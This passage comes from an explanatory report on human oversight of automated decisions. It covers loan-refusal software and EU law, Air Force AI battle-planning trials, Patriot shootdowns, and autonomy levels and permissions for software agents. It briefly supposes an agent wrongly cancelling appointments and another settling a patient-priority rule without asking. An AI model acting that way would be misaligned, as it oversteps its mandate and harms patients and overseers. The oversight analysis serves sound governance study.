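Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025, the government said it would bring forward permits for small taxi and bus services with no safety driver to spring 2026, and that it expected the full scheme to take effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, private motorists in Britain won't have the immunity before then. Until they do, anyone at the wheel of a car that steers itself is still its driver in law and has to keep watching the road.

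## Loan decisions that staff must explain

A bank clerk who has to tell a customer that software has refused her loan may not know the reason and may be unable to change the decision. The clerk then has less control than a driver supervising an automated car, who can at least brake.

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used such systems: six doctors, five bankers and loan officers, and five people whose employers used software to schedule staff, allocate resources or recommend decisions. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes, took place at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the system. They then asked questions about each system much like the four asked about the sepsis alarm.

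### Assistant, arbiter and manager

They found three roles. The doctors' software was an assistant because it suggested a diagnosis or marked something on a scan, while the doctor made the decision and answered for it. One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when a scan's quality might make its output unreliable.

The bankers' automated underwriting system was an arbiter. It approved or denied each loan, and staff passed the decision on to the customer. This is roughly level 7 on the ten-level scale, where the computer acts and then informs a person. The system needed little from staff after that, so it had a lot of authority but was not much of a teammate.

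When software has the manager role, workers are expected to follow it and need a reason to depart from it. At a multinational chain, software assigned the crew to their stations, and someone came in weekly to check that they were following it. One crew member admitted that they complied for a while after each check and then went back to their own arrangements.

Lee and colleagues classified a recruiting director's software as a manager, even though it only made recommendations, as the doctors' software did. Doctors are supposed to question their software, whereas a recruiter who disagreed with a recommendation had to justify the disagreement to the team. The same program could therefore be an assistant or a manager, depending on whether staff have to justify disagreeing with it.

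| Role | Who issues the decision | What the worker has to justify | What the worker needs an explanation for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The worker | Their own decision | Checking the software against their own reasoning |
| Arbiter | The software | The software's decision, to a customer | Telling the customer why, and what to do next |
| Manager | The software, unless someone objects | Departing from the software | Challenging patterns, such as who always gets the best station |

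### The bankers' accounts

Lee and colleagues introduced the term "accountability-authority asymmetry". Their clearest examples came from the bankers, who had to answer for the software's decisions. A 21-year-old banker said of her customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Lee and colleagues call a worker in her position the "explainer-of-record".

A loan officer said that his system often gave him only "no" or "refer with caution". He remembered it approving one applicant and denying that person's friend, whose circumstances were very similar, and he could do little more than apologise. The bankers wanted to know which factors led to a refusal and what the customer could change. In a separate design exercise, finance workers sketched explanations for customers to read, including the changes that would have produced a different answer.

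Even the two branch managers among the five had few ways to add missing context or change the system's result. Both described customers whose bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance, and they thought the system had missed something important about these people.

A bank has some reason to limit what its branches can change. If managers can approve or refuse loans on instinct, two branches may treat the same customer differently. But a bank could let a manager attach a hospital bill and send the case to a central underwriter without letting her decide the loan herself.

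The bankers' accountability was also fairly mild. A disappointed customer can complain or go to another bank, but Lee and colleagues don't report that any of the five faced discipline or a lawsuit for refusing a loan. They had much less at stake than an operator in Elish's moral crumple zone.

Interviews with five bankers can show that this arrangement exists and what it is like, but not how common it is. They can't separate the effect of the role from that of the industry, because all the arbiters were in banks and all the assistants were in medicine. Doctors may have kept their authority because of their training and professional status, whatever their software did. Lee and colleagues interviewed no customers and none of the people who had bought or designed the systems, so a bank may have had an appeal procedure that its clerks didn't know about. A second researcher's labels for parts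 of the interviews closely matched the first's, but the three roles came from later discussion.

### When a credit score is a decision

The bankers said that the software decided. A company that supplies such software may say that it only provides information, as a German company argued in a case that reached the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU).

SCHUFA sells credit scores to lenders. Each score estimates, from the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics, how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that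 the lenders made the actual decisions.

After the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, OQ went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Cloisters, a barristers' chambers, notes in *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* that no earlier judgment had settled how far this protection extends.

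The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, took the three conditions in Article 22 in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but it covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects, and its preamble says a decision may include "a measure". The Court concluded that the term was broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
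2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. The Court applied this condition to the production of the score, which SCHUFA did automatically from personal data. It didn't matter at this step whether a person at the bank looked at the score afterwards.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The German court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led to a refusal in almost all cases. That was significant enough.

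Producing the score was therefore an automated decision in its own right, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court also reasoned that if the score counted only as preparation for the lender's decision, SCHUFA could avoid the duties that come with automated decisions, including the duty to explain the logic behind them. The lender might have those duties, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A customer who was refused a loan could then find that neither company was both required and able to explain the refusal.

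So a company can't escape Article 22 by describing its score as an aid to somebody else's decision, because the test is how much the score affects the result. By contrast, radiologists in the Swedish screening trial often overruled the software's special flag, so the flag didn't determine who was recalled the way a low SCHUFA score determined who was refused a loan.

This test depends heavily on the facts. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law, considers it less clear that a score is a decision, and notes that the Court relied on the German court's finding about how banks behave. If one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score and another refuses 60, the score might be a decision only at the first bank, even though the agency calculated it the same way for both. The Court gave no percentage at which a lender begins to draw "strongly" on a score.

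According to the lawyer Boardman in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the practical result is that Article 22 binds the credit agency as well as the lender. Article 22 prohibits such an automated decision unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give her side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The bank that had turned OQ down wasn't a party to the case.

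### What the customer can ask to know

A second case established what an explanation has to contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a ten-euro-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her information suggesting her credit was very good. It also told her it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her.

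An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling refused to act, saying the agency had already done its duty. CK went back to court. An expert appointed by that court thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also thought she should get a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so she could check whether the agency had told her the truth.

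The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data. The customer has to be able to understand the explanation, however complex the system is, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

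This is close to what the American bankers wanted. The 21-year-old had asked, "Which levers do I need to pull?" Some answers of this kind are more useful than others. A customer who learns that she would have passed without a certain debt can pay it off. If she learns that she would have passed had she been ten years older, she can't change her age, but she may have grounds to complain of discrimination.

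An agency also can't refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the agency's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled that such a blanket rule is incompatible with the GDPR.

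The customer has the right to an explanation, and the company that made the automated decision must provide it. Neither judgment gives a bank clerk a right to know why the software refused someone, and neither covers the US loans that bankers dealt with in Lee and colleagues' study.

### The overseer in the EU's AI Act

The GDPR lets customers ask for a human to intervene after an automated decision. The EU's AI Act adds requirements about the person who supervises a "high-risk" system, a category that includes AI for assessing credit.

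Article 14 concerns design. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, under which the provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it do several things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- interpret its output correctly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
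- choose not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output in a particular case;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop.

For a loan system, the fourth item matters most. An overseer who can see refusals on a screen but can't reverse them doesn't have the power that Article 14 describes. The third item is weaker than it sounds, because people who know about automation bias may still be prone to it. Article 14 also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves providers some room to argue. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but Article 14 doesn't require this second check for loan refusals.

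Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. The organisation's main duty, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, is to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. A bank that trained its clerks to understand the score but let no one reverse a refusal would fail on authority. If it let a manager reverse refusals but never taught her what the score meant, it would fail on training. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, criticises firms for assuming that an organisational chart proves they have oversight.

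The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires employers to inform staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those staff at work. Under that rule, the crew at the multinational chain would have learned that software was going to assign their stations, but not why the same colleague always got the bar.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July, and National Law Review reports that the date for credit assessment and other stand-alone high-risk uses is now 2 December 2027. For AI built into products covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements that weren't ready in time. It also softens a separate duty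 on training, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, where before they had to ensure it was sufficient.

Until December 2027, a European customer who wants to challenge an automated refusal has to rely mainly on the GDPR and the two judgments.

### One refused application

Suppose Clara applies to a German bank for 8,000 euros to replace her car. A credit agency's records still list a 600-euro debt as unpaid, though she paid it last year. The agency estimates a 91 per cent chance that she will repay the new loan. The bank's software refuses anyone below 94 per cent, so it refuses her within seconds, and the clerk's screen shows only "declined". With a correct record, the estimate would have been 95 per cent and the software would have approved the loan.

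| | What they do | What they can see | Can they change the result? | Do they have to explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agency | Calculates the score | The debt record and the formula, but not Clara's receipt | Yes, by correcting the record and sending a new score | Yes, if lenders draw strongly on its scores |
| Bank's credit department | Sets the cut-off and runs the software | The score and the cut-off, but not how the agency reached the score | Yes, by making an exception | Yes, for its own automated refusal, but it can't explain the score |
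| Clerk | Gives Clara the answer | "Declined", and the receipt if Clara brings it | No | The judgments place no duty on her personally, but Clara asks her first |
| Clara | Applies, and asks why | Her receipt, but not the agency's record until she requests it | Only by persuading the agency or the bank | No |

Only Clara and the clerk can see the receipt that would settle the matter, and neither can change the result. The agency and the credit department can change it, but they have no reason to look at the case again until somebody tells them about the mistake. The clerk's lack of authority therefore harms Clara, as well as making the conversation awkward for the clerk.

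The agency could give Clara a useful explanation in one sentence, by telling her that she would have scored 95 without the 600-euro debt. She could then send the receipt and ask for a correction. If the agency refused to explain, she could complain to the data protection authority and then go to court, but this could delay her car loan for years. CK won her first court ruling in October 2019, and the CJEU's judgment came in February 2025.

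From December 2027, the bank will also need an overseer who can reverse the software's refusal. Article 26 doesn't require the overseer to be the clerk, so the bank could appoint an analyst at head office whom Clara never meets. The clerk would still have nothing to tell Clara unless the bank also gave the clerk a way to send the receipt to the analyst and a date by which to expect an answer.

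## Battle planning by machine with a human choosing

The officers who tested planning software for the US Air Force could reject anything it proposed, but the number of proposals made choosing difficult. In one trial, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

The Air Force calls these trials Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each lasts about two weeks. Programmers from several companies and one military unit write prototype tools in Las Vegas, while air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, test them and tell the programmers what doesn't work.

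Battle planning aims to produce a course of action, a sequence of steps that achieves what the commander wants. A plan to bomb a radar station might specify the aircraft, its route, where it refuels and which other aircraft jams the enemy's defences. Unlike the synthetic pilot in the drone crew, the software carries out none of these steps. A program that ranks options for a person to choose from has an assistant's role, although a squadron commander quoted in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) called the tools "digital teammates".

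### Three trials in 2025

Most of the published figures come from Air Force press releases. These include the Department of Defense's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), on the second trial, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), on the third. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) adds details of the second trial that Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, gave reporters.

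| Trial | Task | People alone | Software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Work out which actions are possible and permitted against a target or other object | Not published | Decisions seven times faster when people used it | Error rates similar to people's |
| DASH 2, July | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Error rates similar to people's; about 70% valid for one company |
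| DASH 3, September | Generate full courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 97% viable for the best system, 48% for people |

The speed figures for DASH 2 depend on what is counted. Eight seconds is 120 times faster than 16 minutes, but Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold difference per plan because the software also produced more plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, put the difference at only sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The DASH 3 figures are also slightly inconsistent. Ohlund said the software was up to 90 per cent faster, but that would cut 19 minutes to nearly two, not to the reported time of under one minute.

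### The best machine against ordinary people

The 97 per cent figure is for the best system in DASH 3, while the 48 per cent is for typical human performance. Seven teams of programmers took part, and Henley gives no score for the other six or for the best human crew. The top score also probably includes some luck, so it may slightly overstate how good the winning system is. It is still reasonable to care about the best system, because the Air Force could buy it for every command post but can't staff every post with its best planner. The system would first need to win again on new problems, though.

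Henley also omits much of what made the task hard for people. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund explained that the organisers had deliberately put the participants under stress and taken them outside their normal training. The participants had about 20 pages to read beforehand and an hour to solve problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare as well as aircraft. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The programs had the same documents, but the winning company had cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so its software could use them.

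Weather is another gap. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude's example of a bad plan from DASH 2 was the software proposing an infrared-guided weapon for a cloudy day. The DASH 3 simulation still couldn't fully represent weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for instance by declaring an airfield closed. The 97 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that anyone had fixed the infrared problem.

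The most important missing figure is the share of plans people made with the software's help that were viable. DASH 2 compared crews with and without the tools, but the release gives the software's accuracy, not the crews'. For DASH 3, the only evidence is the impression of a participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force could carry out.

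### Chained programs in 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force connected the three tasks in a larger trial called MASH. One program suggested what to do about a target, a second, from a different company, ranked the weapons for it, and a third added supporting aircraft and other resources to make a full plan. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) cites Captain Adam Sochia, who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. Some of that improvement may have come from the week's practice rather than the software. Practice may also have affected the results of DASH 1, where battle managers worked through one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them.

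Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis of the MASH data was still under way. Error rates matter more when programs work in a chain. If each of the three programs were right nine times in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, only about 73 per cent of plans would be free of mistakes.

Another DASH followed in July, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command, 2026). A Space Force officer led the crew, and while the scenario was running, the organisers changed the rules of engagement, which set out when forces may fire. This is a good test because software that ranks plans under the old rules could recommend an attack that is no longer allowed. The article gives no performance figures for the July DASH.

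### Six-tenths of a second

One company's software produced 6,000 solutions in DASH 2, which works out at 300 options and three minutes per problem. A battle manager who wanted to look at every option would have had 0.6 seconds for each. The software ranked the options, so she could limit herself to the first few.

| Options she looks at per problem | Time for each |
|---|---|
| All 300 | 0.6 seconds |
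| The top 10 | 18 seconds |
| The top 3 | 1 minute |
| The top 1 | 3 minutes |

She would have this long for each plan only if she did nothing else for the whole hour. People needed about five minutes to devise each plan in DASH 2. A minute might be enough to check one, but 18 seconds probably isn't if she has to look up how a missile finds its target and then check the cloud cover.

If she reads only the top three plans, the ranking has eliminated the other 297 without anyone looking at them. She still makes the decision, but the software heavily influences it, as Johnson and colleagues warned when they criticised the ten-level scale. If the plan that best protects a nearby village is ranked 40th, she can't choose it unless she knows to ask for it, for example by telling the software to rank the plans again with more weight on civilian safety.

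The person choosing may lack the knowledge to judge an unfamiliar plan. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that he valued the software because it suggested things he wouldn't have thought of, such as using a satellite instead of a reconnaissance aircraft, but that he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' systems. The suggestions most useful to him are therefore also the hardest for him to check. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey recommends starting with narrow tasks, because people can still judge roughly what the answer should look like. The DASH trials, however, have been moving towards broader tasks.

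In a real operation, a second person would usually make a choice too. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that an air battle manager has no authority to order a cyber-attack or use a space weapon, and has to "package the options for the general". The general may have more time to think, but sees only the options that both the software and the battle manager have selected.

### Whether the person improves the result

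Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the more accurate of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. People evidently overruled the AI in many cases where it was right. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. People who are good at a task seem better at knowing when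 to ignore the machine.

If the DASH 3 figures are right, battle planning looks more like the hotel reviews. Suppose the software produces 100 plans, of which 97 are viable, and a battle manager rejects two of the three bad ones and five of the good ones. If she replaces those seven with her own plans, of which 48 per cent are viable, the total falls slightly, to about 95. If she instead takes the next seven plans on the software's list, and those are as good as the rest, the total rises to about 99. She rejects the same plans in both cases, so the gain comes from having good replacements ready.

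Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses in tasks where people made decisions and signs of gains in tasks where they created something, though few of the experiments were of the second kind. DASH involves both, because the software drafts a plan and a person may revise it or only choose it. Nguyen's description of a starting point to build from fits the more promising kind of task, but three minutes per problem leaves little time to build.

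*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), a newer review, covers 28 studies of creative work. People with AI did somewhat better than people without it, but their ideas were less varied. In war, less variety could help an enemy who learns what kind of plan the software tends to rank first.

None of these averages fully measures what a person adds to a battle plan, because they cover only viability. A tactically sound plan can still be unlawful or use up tankers that another unit needs tomorrow. A commander may reject a plan for such reasons, and a viability score would count that rejection as a mistake.

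### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision made no major change to policy and bans no particular weapon.

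The rule is deliberately flexible. The US government explained in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks that the appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and needn't involve manual control. A commander might properly exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to switch on a ship's missile defences, even if the defences then fire without further approval. But nobody can tell from the phrase whether 18 seconds for a plan is enough.

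The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* probably doesn't cover DASH, because it excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a program that only ranks plans seems to fall under that exclusion. If a commander carries out a plan with an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, the directive does apply to the weapon, and anyone who authorises its use must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. A bad ranking could therefore influence the decision to attack well before the directive applied.

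The policy may be changing. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

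The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, from the same month, would instead put the judgment rule into law and require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment, which would cover tools like those in DASH. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't define this judgment, and the bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it.

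### Meaningful human control

Many critics of autonomous weapons prefer to ask for "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the phrase a more exact meaning, partly to prevent responsibility gaps. They set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
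- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve strikes, since a system could track human reasons well while acting alone. A person could also approve every strike without either condition being met.

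One could test tracking in DASH by placing a hospital beside a target and checking whether attacks that endanger the hospital fall in the rankings. The DASH 2 software responded to the right sort of thing when it ranked options by the commander's intent and the changing situation. It failed to respond to a relevant fact when it proposed an infrared weapon for use in cloud, though a battle manager who noticed the error could correct it. Battle managers also weigh risk to civilians when they choose a weapon, but the Air Force has published no results on how well the software's rankings reflected that risk. On the published evidence, DASH 2 met the tracking condition only in part, and nobody outside the Air Force can judge the later trials.

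Tracing is harder to satisfy because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require one person, not just the team as a whole, to have both the understanding and the responsibility. The programmers understand the code but may know little about the effects of a strike. Battle managers know air operations but not necessarily the satellites and ships in the plans. The general has legal responsibility for the attack but may never have seen the software fail. In Las Vegas, the programmers sat beside the battle managers and could answer questions. During a war, the general would need to have learned the software's weaknesses beforehand, perhaps by watching it plan badly in exercises.

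A general who had that training and looked closely at three plans could plausibly satisfy the tracing condition. A general who approved the top plan for each of 20 problems in an hour, without knowing how the software had ranked the plans, would have formal authority but not meaningful control.

### The Patriot shootdowns

DASH was a simulation, so no one had to answer for a bad plan. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has been used in war. Patriot tracks and classifies objects in the sky. It can engage them automatically unless an operator intervenes, or it can wait for an operator's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews had one option to consider at a time.

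On 23 March, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing its two crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, so the soldiers believed it was heading for them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry (2004). The Tornado didn't respond to the electronic identification signal, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the soldiers had incomplete information about the air traffic around them.

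The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had the power to hold fire but no good evidence that they should. They thought a missile was heading towards them, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, so waiting would have seemed reckless.

The next day, an American F-16's instruments warned its pilot that a radar was targeting him. He fired and hit the radar, which belonged to a Patriot unit. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). The system was in automatic mode, but the soldiers had put the launchers on standby as a precaution. When a false track of an incoming ballistic missile appeared, a commander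 ordered the launchers to be ready. The crew used the same switch to ready the launchers and to hold fire, so an order meant only as preparation removed the last barrier, and the system fired.

In 2005, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the system had operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the Army, thought this wouldn't be enough by itself. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that operators also need much deeper training, because someone who doesn't understand how the system makes mistakes can't supervise it properly, a view close to the tracing condition.

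Very little formal accountability followed. The British inquiry found that the soldiers who shot down the Tornado had complied with their rules of engagement, and there is no public record of a court-martial over either aircraft. The families had little chance of suing, because American law bars claims against the government over wartime combat and most claims over the deaths of its own service members. The soldiers didn't become a moral crumple zone, as Vasquez arguably did after the Tempe crash, but nobody above them publicly took the blame either.

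The Defense Science Board found that the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones had performed poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

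## Software agents described as coworkers

The Patriot crews' authority depended on a few settings, such as whether the system fired automatically or waited for them. A company has far more to set for a software agent, which is a program, now usually based on a language model, that plans and carries out a series of steps in other software to reach a goal. The agent's authority consists of the accounts it can log in to, what it may do in each, how much it may spend, and which actions must wait for a person's approval.

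Suppose a hospital has an agent that works on its booking software. The agent's account lets it read the code and propose changes, but not open medical records. It can spend up to 50 pounds a day on text messages, so if it mistakenly kept sending every patient the same reminder, it would reach that limit fairly soon. It needs approval to change the live system or to cancel more than five appointments.

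Blocking an agent's account from opening medical records is a much firmer limit than instructing the agent not to open them, because the agent might misinterpret the instruction. The choice of account also affects whether people can tell who did what. If the agent cancels 300 appointments using a developer's login, the log will show the developer's name.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes agency from autonomy. An agent has more agency if it can use more tools, and more autonomy if its developers designed it to act with less user involvement. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unattended has little agency and a lot of autonomy, while the opposite is true of one that can use email, the web and a company's files but asks before every step. The hospital could make its agent safer by removing permissions or by requiring more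 approvals, but approvals work only if the people giving them are paying attention.

### One change at five levels

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. Their example is an agent that researches the economic impact of AI, but the levels apply equally well to software work. Suppose the hospital wants to let patients cancel appointments by text message, so that the booking system can offer the free slot to someone on the waiting list. Ruth, a developer, gives the job to the agent.

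| Ruth's role | What the agent does | What Ruth does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests lines of code when she asks | Plans the change, writes most of it, and accepts or rejects each suggestion |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and writes the part that reads patients' texts | Edits the plan, writes the waiting-list part, and can take over the agent's work |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and writes the whole change, and asks her who should get a free slot first | Answers, comments and requests changes, but may be unable to edit the code herself |
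| 4. Approver | Gives the slot to whoever has waited longest, writes and tests the change, and asks permission to release it | Supplies any missing password, and approves or refuses the release |
| 5. Observer | Makes all the decisions and releases the change | Reads the log, and can only switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as something developers choose. An agent could use the same model and tools at every level of autonomy, so even a very capable agent can be designed to ask before each step.

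For patients, the most important difference is between levels 3 and 4. At level 3, the agent asks Ruth who should get a free slot, and she might answer that urgent cases come first. At level 4, the agent has already chosen to give it to the patient who has waited longest. Ruth can refuse the release, but to spot the problem she would have to find that choice among several hundred lines of code and realise that it puts a routine check-up ahead of a suspected cancer. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can stop approval from becoming a rubber stamp, but don't answer the question. They also point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky may be about as risky as one that needs none.

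A level-4 agent doesn't fit any single level of the ten-level scale from 1978. It waits for approval before the release, as at level 5 of that scale, but it settles the waiting-list rule without asking anyone. Approvals cover only actions that somebody thought to list or that the agent recognises as important.

The agent is most like a teammate at level 2, where it and Ruth each do part of the job and need each other's work. At level 5 it needs almost nothing from her, so the word "coworker" doesn't fit the agents with the most authority well.

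The names of the levels can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one on which "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the AI. An AI consultant on that scale acts only when a person calls on it, whereas on Feng's scale the consultant is the user, who has let the agent take the lead. A hospital that buys a "consultant-level" agent should ask the seller which scale the term comes from.

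Feng and colleagues think level 1 suits high-stakes expert work and level 4 suits jobs with many small, low-stakes decisions. They see a case for level 5 when the agent can't affect the outside world, or when human involvement would make the result worse. They propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that developers renew the certificate when they change the agent's model, tools or surroundings. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, adopts the five levels, with stricter controls at the higher ones.

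### Executives, consultants and sellers

*Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026), an opinion article in Fortune, cites a 2025 study by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG. In that study, 76 per cent of executives viewed agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool. The figure measures executives' opinions, not what agents can do or how the staff who work with them see them.

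In their own research, Ferrazzi and Smith found that people often think of an agent in one of five ways.

| The agent as | What the person does | Example | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Gives it a bounded task and checks the result | Summarising a meeting | Too little supervision once the agent can act more freely |
| Intern | Explains the work, inspects it closely and gradually hands over more | Drafting a briefing for a client | Wasting time on checking work it already does reliably |
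| Service provider | Sets the goal and limits, and leaves the method to the agent | Buying supplies within cost and quality targets | Losing sight of how it does the work |
| Teammate | Works with it continuously on a shared problem | Tracking decisions during a product launch | Assuming it knows what colleagues know, or shares responsibility |
| Expert | Asks it for specialist advice | Finding business risks in a complex dataset | Failing to question its conclusions |

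They add that one agent can fill several of these roles, depending on the task, and that calling it a teammate doesn't determine how much authority it should have. They want a person to remain accountable in every role. Shneiderman would presumably agree with all of this except the word "teammate". Their account of Wiles's experiment is less careful, because it omits that the drop in errors caught was limited to firms with AI on the organisation chart.

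Some people who recommend the word have a financial interest in it. Ferrazzi coaches leadership teams on human-AI teaming. The article quotes the head of Rivio.ai, a start-up whose purchasing agents take over work that companies used to outsource. BCG sells advice on AI, although its research institute also helped run the experiment that found problems with the label. A company that calls its product a "digital employee" can invite buyers to compare the price with a salary rather than with the price of other software. These interests don't make the advice wrong, but they are a reason to ask what an agent is allowed to do before accepting the label.

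### Who signs and who pays

Organisations that favour the term "teammate" still tend to want a named person to be responsible for the agent's work. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) predicts that AI teammates will spread to every critical sector, but recommends that each system have one documented human owner, "not a committee".

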